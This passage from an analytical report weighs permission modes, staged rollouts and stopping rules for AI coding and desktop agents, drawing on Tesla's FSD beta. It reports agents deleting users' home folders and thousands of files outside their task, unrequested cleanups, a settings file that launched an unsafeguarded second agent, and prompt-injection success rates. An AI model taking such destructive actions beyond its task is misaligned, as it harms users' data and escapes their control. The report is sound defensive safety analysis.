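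### Who should bear the loss

After the July deletions, some commentators blamed the users. Vaughan argued that the sandbox "was never optional". AkitaOnRails rejects the idea that people who run agents freely deserve what they get, but still holds them mostly responsible. AkitaOnRails argues that vague instructions usually cause the trouble, and that a machine on which one bad command can cause permanent loss was already badly run. In Claude Code's warning about `bypassPermissions`, Anthropic similarly asks users to accept responsibility for what the agent does.

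This argument has some merit. Full access is useful to people who know what they are doing, the products carry warnings against it, and only the user knows which files matter. A backup also protects against data loss from theft, fire and failed drives, which no AI developer can prevent.

But the argument depends on users having made an informed choice. Some people turned on full access just to get past an error, and anyone who accepted the warning a year ago was using a different model. Vague instructions don't explain July's `HOME` mistake either. AkitaOnRails cites five months of heavy use without an accident as evidence for discipline. But at 20 errors per million sessions, someone who ran ten sessions a day for five months would have only a 3% chance of seeing an error.

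The other side argues that developers should plan for full access because they know people will choose it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published evidence that many people do, so they have little basis for treating it as a rare misuse.

It also helps to ask who could prevent the loss with the least effort. In the earlier growth example, 300,000 people ran agents unprotected. If each spent an hour setting up a backup, they would spend about 150 years of working time in total. A small team could build a check on deletion targets in far less time, and it would protect people who never get round to making a backup. Backups are still worth recommending because they would cover some losses that the check would miss, but the developer should be expected to include any limit that barely inconveniences users.

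A user's consent also covers only that user. Lemos's customers lost data because of an agent they had never heard of. When an agent could harm other people, the user's acceptance of the risk does very little to justify it, and the case for limits that stay on is much stronger.

### Would safer full access encourage more risk?

A developer might worry that making full access safer will attract more people to it, or make its users careless. Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this had cancelled out the benefit. Later research on seat-belt laws generally found that the laws still saved lives.

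There is little direct evidence for agents. Salerno and colleagues found that 55.1% of respondents were more likely to grant permission when safeguards limited risky actions, and even more said this about an isolated agent. That shows people respond to protection, but it is sensible to give an agent more freedom inside a container. AkitaOnRails has good backups and spent two months with every permission prompt off, which fits the pattern, but this is one person who had recommended snapshots for years. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found no link between the safeguards developers used and the autonomy they granted. Neither study followed people before and after a product became safer.

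Suppose new limits in the three-configuration example halve the average loss for people without backups, from 300 hours to 150. If nobody changes their behaviour, the total falls from 319 hours to 169. Full access would have to grow from 20% of sessions to about 38% to cancel the gain. If the limits cut the average loss to 30 hours, the total would stay below 319 even if every session moved to full access.

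A bigger danger is that people will stop keeping backups. If the limits only halve the loss and everyone with a backup stops keeping one, the total rises to 604 hours. Developers should therefore avoid advertising a holding area as a replacement for backups. The limits also can't reverse a password leak, and each session that leaves the sandbox adds to the risk of one.

Risk compensation is a good reason to watch what users do after a change and to limit network access as well as deletions, but on the evidence so far, it doesn't justify leaving full access dangerous.

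### Choosing settings for one product

Take an agent that edits office documents on people's laptops. Its developer could decide on the settings in this order:

1. List what the agent could do that the user can't reverse. For this product, that includes deleting or overwriting documents, sending emails and uploading files.
2. Make as many of those actions as possible reversible in every mode, including full access. A holding area and automatic snapshots would cover most lost documents. Emails and uploads stay on the list.
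3. Start new users in a sandbox that covers ordinary work, with automated review of requests to leave it. If many harmless requests reach the reviewer, the developer should adjust the sandbox first. OpenAI recommends adding the specific folders and commands people need, and warns that broad exceptions can remove the boundary altogether.
4. Decide when to interrupt. Stopping an action is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose an interruption costs one minute. If a mistaken deletion would cost 300 hours, the agent should stop even when the chance of a mistake is only 1 in 18,000. If the user could restore the files in five minutes, it should stop only when the chance is above 1 in 5.
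5. Save prompts for actions that remain irreversible, and describe the result in plain words. Codex already does part of this. According to OpenAI, it always asks before using a tool in a connected app if the tool is labelled destructive.
6. Offer full access for people who need it, but have it expire at the end of the session and show the warning again when the model changes. When someone turns it on, the harness can check for a recent backup and offer to set one up.
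7. Record how many sessions use full access before and after each change, along with losses and restored files. If a new safeguard makes people leave the sandbox, the developer can compare the increase with the break-even point, which was 38% of sessions in the example above.

The second step comes so early because of the fourth. Once users can easily get their documents back, most deletions no longer need a prompt, and users have less reason to turn the safeguards off. Emails to clients would still need one, because an email sent to the wrong client can't be taken back.

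The answer would be different for an agent that manages live databases. A snapshot of the laptop wouldn't help, and the people who lose data may not be the ones who chose the settings. The agent's developer could reasonably refuse to offer full access to live data and let the agent work on a copy instead.

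## Releasing an agent in stages

Safer settings limit the damage one mistake can do, while a staged rollout limits how many people encounter the mistake before somebody finds it. The developer releases the agent to larger and larger groups, usually employees, then invited testers, then people who opt in to a preview, and finally everyone. Before each expansion, the developer decides whether to continue. A mistake that does its damage when the agent has full access will stay hidden if the early groups rarely grant full access or can easily restore their files.

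### How each stage selects its users

Employees get the agent first because the company can watch them closely and repair any damage it does. Some employees are as careless as anyone else. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file at OpenAI that always allowed a command that started a second copy of Codex with no safeguards. But by April 2026, automated review accounted for most of the company's internal use of the Codex desktop app. Employees who choose full access usually have a managed laptop, code on a company server and an IT department that can restore files, so a developer who counts only permanent losses at this stage will think the model is safer than it is.

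Invited testers are people or organisations the developer trusts. In June 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to users the White House had approved. Large organisations are untypical users because they tend to have security teams, and an administrator can forbid full access for everyone. Individual testers can be just as untypical. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the August 2025 pilot of its browser agent, for which the company wanted 1,000 Max plan subscribers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups. These criteria protect the testers but exclude the people with the most to lose.

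Users who opt in to a preview are keen enough to join a waiting list or install unfinished software, and many pay for an expensive plan because they use the product heavily. The preview is probably the first stage in which many people run the agent unprotected.

General release eventually brings in people who never went looking for an agent, but the first users are still enthusiasts. GPT-5.6 had been public for only a day when Shumer lost most of a home folder.

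### Browser and desktop agents in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have released these agents in stages, mostly by subscription plan and operating system. OpenAI's Operator is an agent that fills in forms and orders groceries on the web, and the company described the first stage of its release as "starting small". The dates for Anthropic's products come mainly from the company's *Release notes*, *Cowork* and *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

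| Product | First users outside the company | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | US Pro subscribers, January 2025 | Plus, Team and Enterprise plans to follow |
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers, August 2025 | All Max subscribers on 24 November, all paid plans on 18 December, general release no earlier than late July 2026 |
| Cowork | Max subscribers on macOS, 12 January 2026 | Pro on 16 January, Team and Enterprise on 23 January, Windows on 10 February, general release on 9 April |
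| Auto mode in Claude Code | Team plan, 24 March 2026 | All users on 10 July, default on Pro, Max and Team from 14 August |
| Computer use in Codex | macOS users, April 2026 | EU and UK users to follow |

The choice of operating system matters because some mistakes can happen on only one system. Cowork ran only on Macs for its first month, and use on a Mac could not reveal a mistake with Windows junctions like the one that destroyed 48,000 files in September.

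Cowork's stages were also short. Pro subscribers got it four days after Max subscribers, which is long enough to notice a common fault but not a rare one. Anthropic said it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people would use it for and how to improve it. It warned users that Claude could delete local files if told to, and might misunderstand an instruction.

Anthropic published test results at each major step in releasing Claude in Chrome. Before the pilot, prompt-injection attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, Anthropic reported a 1.4% success rate against its newest model, using a different, adaptive attacker. It widened access to all Max subscribers while warning that even 1% was a meaningful risk. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports results from harder attacks. With all safeguards on, none succeeded against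 Claude Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The tests changed too much for figures from different stages to be compared directly. The figures also don't show how often the agent makes mistakes without an attacker, such as deleting something by accident.

Some of these releases expanded both what the agent could do and who could use it. Cowork first ran in an isolated virtual machine and could access only folders the user had chosen. In March, Anthropic added computer use, which lets the agent operate whatever is on the screen. At first, Claude in Chrome could not use financial websites, and it asked for permission before risky actions unless the user turned on an experimental autonomous mode. At general release, automated review replaced most of those permission requests.

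However, updates often added new users and gave the agent more freedom at the same time. The November update that opened Claude in Chrome to all Max subscribers also let them approve a plan once and leave the agent to carry it out. If mistakes had increased that week, Anthropic would have needed separate figures for each mode to tell which change caused the increase.

Releasing a safeguard in stages can also leave some users with access to a riskier mode but not the safeguard. Anthropic took three and a half months to extend auto mode from Team customers to everyone, which is reasonable for a feature that people will rely on to review an agent's actions. But Anthropic offered auto mode as a safer alternative to running without permission prompts, which users could already do and could keep doing while they waited.

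### How many clean sessions are enough

If a preview ends after *n* sessions and nobody has lost a home folder, the developer can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true rate of such losses is below about 3/*n*. If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of sessions, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

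To rule out a rate of 20 failures per million full-access sessions, a developer needs 3 ÷ 0.00002 = 150,000 full-access sessions without a failure. If only 1% of preview sessions use full access, the preview needs 15 million sessions in total. A thousand testers who each ran five sessions a day would take about eight years to complete them. If a quarter of their sessions used full access, which is how often Claude Code users bypassed prompts in June 2026, the preview would take four months.

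A model that makes 5 destructive errors per million sessions is well within the limit, but it has a 53% chance of making at least one in 150,000 sessions and failing the test. After one error, the developer would need about 237,000 sessions in total to rule out a rate of 20 per million, and after two it would need about 315,000.

### When sessions are not independent

The rule assumes that sessions are independent, meaning the result of one gives no information about the next. Sessions on the same computer often break this assumption because they share its folders, links and settings.

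Suppose one computer in 1,000 has an unusual folder link that makes the agent delete the wrong files in 2% of sessions, and the agent never fails anywhere else. The overall failure rate is 20 per million sessions. If 150,000 people run one session each, the chance of seeing no failure is 5%, as the rule predicts. If 1,000 people run 150 sessions each, the chance is 39%, mainly because the group may not include such a computer. If 10,000 people run 15 sessions each, it is 7%. A developer should therefore recruit many testers for a short time rather than a few for a long time, and report the number of computers as well as the number of sessions.

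If the developer changes the model, its instructions or the harness halfway through a preview, the earlier sessions tested a different version of the product. The developer need not restart the count of sessions after changing the colour of a menu, but should after changing how the harness starts a new shell.

The calculation also assumes that the developer hears about every failure. If users report only half of them, it takes 300,000 sessions to reach the same limit. The result also applies only to people like the testers. Even a million sessions without a failure on programmers' machines would not show how safely the agent handles a folder of family photographs.

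### Tesla's high-scoring drivers

Tesla chose cautious users first when it released its "Full Self-Driving" beta. The software steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla began with a small group in October 2020. According to Carscoops (2021), the group grew to about 2,000 people, mostly employees and devoted owners.

In autumn 2021 Tesla began scoring other owners' driving from 0 to 100. Drivers lost points for hard braking, following too closely, aggressive turns, collision warnings and being locked out of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021) reports that Musk planned to start with about 1,000 owners who had perfect scores, wait several days, and then gradually admit owners with scores of 99 and below.

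The early stages did catch one serious fault. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) describes an update that the company sent out late on Saturday 23 October. The next morning, drivers began reporting false collision warnings and sudden braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off automatic braking, restored an older version, or did both. By that evening, engineers had reproduced the fault, which could occur when a car woke from a low-power mode, and on Monday they began sending out a corrected version. The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes.

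That is about one report for every 300 cars, so even a group of 1,000 would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one report. Drivers also notice immediately when their car brakes for no reason.

The beta testers did not reveal a problem with "rolling stops", in which the car passed through some junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) shows that the feature had been in the beta since October 2020 and reached 53,822 cars, yet Tesla knew of no field reports about it. In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Tesla decided to disable it. Drivers had little reason to complain, since the feature worked as Tesla had designed it and they had chosen to turn it on. Some coding-agent users may likewise see little reason to complain about an unrequested cleanup that saves them time, until it deletes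 something they need.

Tesla gradually relaxed its selection. MobileSyrup (2022) reports that Tesla lowered the required score from 100 to 80, that the beta had reached more than 160,000 owners by mid-September 2022, and that anyone in North America who had bought the option could use it from 24 November. A minimum of 80 probably excluded few people, because Tesla expected most drivers to score 80 or above, according to its *Safety Score Beta*.

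In January 2023 NHTSA raised concerns about how Tesla's beta driving system handled yellow lights, stop signs, changing speed limits and turn-only lanes. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but agreed to an update. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 cars. Tesla found 18 warranty claims that might be related, all from before it opened the beta to every buyer. Early users may well have encountered these behaviours, but the regulator asked for the recall.

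Rarer problems emerged much later. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, among about 2.4 million cars with the software. At that rate, the 11,728 cars in the October 2021 recall would have had about 0.04 such crashes. The comparison is rough, because the cars drove for different lengths of time and the true number of crashes is probably higher. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes a separate NHTSA investigation into 2.88 million cars, opened after more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

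None of this shows whether choosing careful drivers prevented crashes, because Tesla did not publish a comparison with a similar group of less careful drivers. The score also measured how well people drove, which may not predict how well they supervise software that drives for them. If the careful drivers did supervise it well, they would have avoided some of the kinds of accidents that less attentive drivers later had, so Tesla could have learned about those dangers only by recording each time a driver took over.

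Careful agent users are even less informative than careful drivers. Drivers can brake when the software makes a mistake, but a user usually can't stop a deletion in time. Careful users mostly protect themselves by keeping the sandbox on, which prevents the most damaging mistakes.

### Widening by configuration

A developer can get around this by deciding separately who may use a new model and in which modes. The harness knows both the model and the permission mode, so it can allow the new model in the sandbox while offering only the previous one in full access. A release could then go as follows:

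| Step | Who gets the new model | Modes open | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employees | All, on machines with tested backups | No unexplained deletions in tests on realistic machines |
| 2 | Anyone who opts in | Sandbox with automated review | Few blocked attempts to delete files outside the project, and a known cause for each |
| 3 | Everyone | Same as step 2, plus full access for 10,000 volunteers with backups | 150,000 full-access sessions without a destructive error |
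| 4 | Everyone | All | Error rate stays below the limit |

The third step avoids the need for 15 million preview sessions. If each volunteer runs five full-access sessions a day, the group completes 150,000 in three days. The developer could extend the step to two weeks to include tasks people do less often, such as clearing out a full disk.

The volunteers should be people who would otherwise run the agent unprotected, with messy home folders and no backup of their own. Their machines are likely to expose the agent's mistakes, whereas Tesla looked for people who were unlikely to let a mistake do harm. The developer can make the harm reversible by setting up a backup for the volunteers and checking that it works before they start. A backup of the machine can't undo a password leak or restore an emptied online database, so volunteers should not give the agent access to passwords or online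 databases.

If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 this way, the harness would have had to record the `HOME` deletions that the sandbox blocked. Otherwise, the mistake would have stayed hidden until OpenAI allowed full access. Where the sandbox doesn't work, as with Claude Code on Windows without WSL2, the developer could start with a virtual machine, as Cowork did.

### Entry criteria and stopping rules

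The developer should write down the conditions for each step before the release begins and before anyone is committed to a launch date. Besides the evidence in the table, it should check that it can switch a mode off and that someone is on duty to read reports, including on weekends, since Tesla's reports came in on a Sunday.

It also has to define a failure. For full access, this could be any case where the agent destroys files outside the task without being asked to, even if the user recovers them. If recovered files didn't count, a group of volunteers with good backups would never record a failure.

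A stopping rule sets how many failures lead to a pause. This table compares three rules for two models over 150,000 full-access sessions, assuming the sessions are independent. One model makes 5 destructive errors per million sessions, which the developer considers acceptable, and the other makes 20.

| Pause after | Chance of pausing the acceptable model | Chance of pausing the worse model |
|---|---|---|
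| First failure | 53% | 95% |
| Second failure | 17% | 80% |
| Third failure | 4% | 58% |

Pausing after the first failure makes sense if it only means turning off full access for a few days, since a needless pause does little harm and engineers can investigate each failure. If a pause meant withdrawing the whole model, a developer might reasonably wait for a second failure. After general release, the developer should instead compare the failure rate with the limit, because at a million full-access sessions a day even the acceptable model would cause about five failures daily. The developer should still pause immediately for a new kind of failure that engineers can reproduce, whatever the rate.

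### Reporting a loss and withdrawing a mode

Users can report a loss most easily from inside the harness. A report command could attach the model version, the permission mode and the last few commands, after showing the user exactly what it will send. The harness could also show a prompt without waiting for a complaint, for example to check whether the user wanted 500 files outside the project to disappear in one session. Users whose computers no longer work need another way to report, such as a web form.

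Reports have to identify the configuration from the start. Tesla told NHTSA that its data did not allow it to uniformly identify crashes that happened with the system engaged. It reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA in June 2024 and began work on an update the next day.

To withdraw a mode quickly, the developer can keep a list on its server of which models may run in which modes, and have the harness check it at the start of each session and every few minutes afterward. If the developer removes full access from the list, the harness finishes the current command, moves the session into the sandbox and explains why. It finishes the command first because stopping abruptly could leave a database half converted. Tesla faced a similar trade-off when it switched off automatic braking, which stopped the false alarms but also removed a safety feature.

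Companies can already withdraw entire models. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. The suspension cut off all users, including careful ones. Withdrawing one mode affects far fewer people, so a developer can do it on weaker evidence.

A server-side list won't reach everyone. Some users work offline or run old versions of the harness. Others know how to modify an open-source harness and can remove the check, though they would at least be aware that they had removed a safeguard.

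### Users who go elsewhere

Withholding full access may push people towards other products. Anyone with API access to the new model can run it in a third-party harness with its own permission rules, and a competitor's agent takes only minutes to install. The developer would lose customers and no longer see the sessions it most needs to study.

Withholding full access could raise or lower total losses, depending on how many users leave for another harness and how much more they lose there. Suppose they lose twice as much per session, on average, as they would with the developer's full access, because the other harness doesn't check what a command will delete. People who stay in the sandbox lose almost nothing, so withholding full access reduces total losses as long as fewer than half of the full-access users leave. If those who left lost ten times as much, the limit would be a tenth.

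There seem to be no published figures on how many users leave in such cases. Anthropic kept Claude in Chrome in testing for at least eleven months, even though it had noted at the start that other companies' browser agents were already appearing. A large company can evidently withstand such a delay, but a smaller one with a single product might not. Some users who leave may be better off if the competitor's agent makes fewer mistakes.

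The developer can give users less reason to leave by keeping the previous model available with full access, announcing how long the restriction will last, and allowing full access to the new model inside disposable containers from the first day. Containers would suit many of the experienced programmers who are most able to switch, though the containers still need limits on network access to prevent leaks.

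Staging access is harder through the API because the developer can't see which permission mode an outside harness is using. The developer could hold back API access until full access opens in its own product, but this would also delay companies that run the model safely on their own servers. A narrower option is to give the makers of popular coding harnesses early API access if they agree to open full access on the same schedule as the developer.
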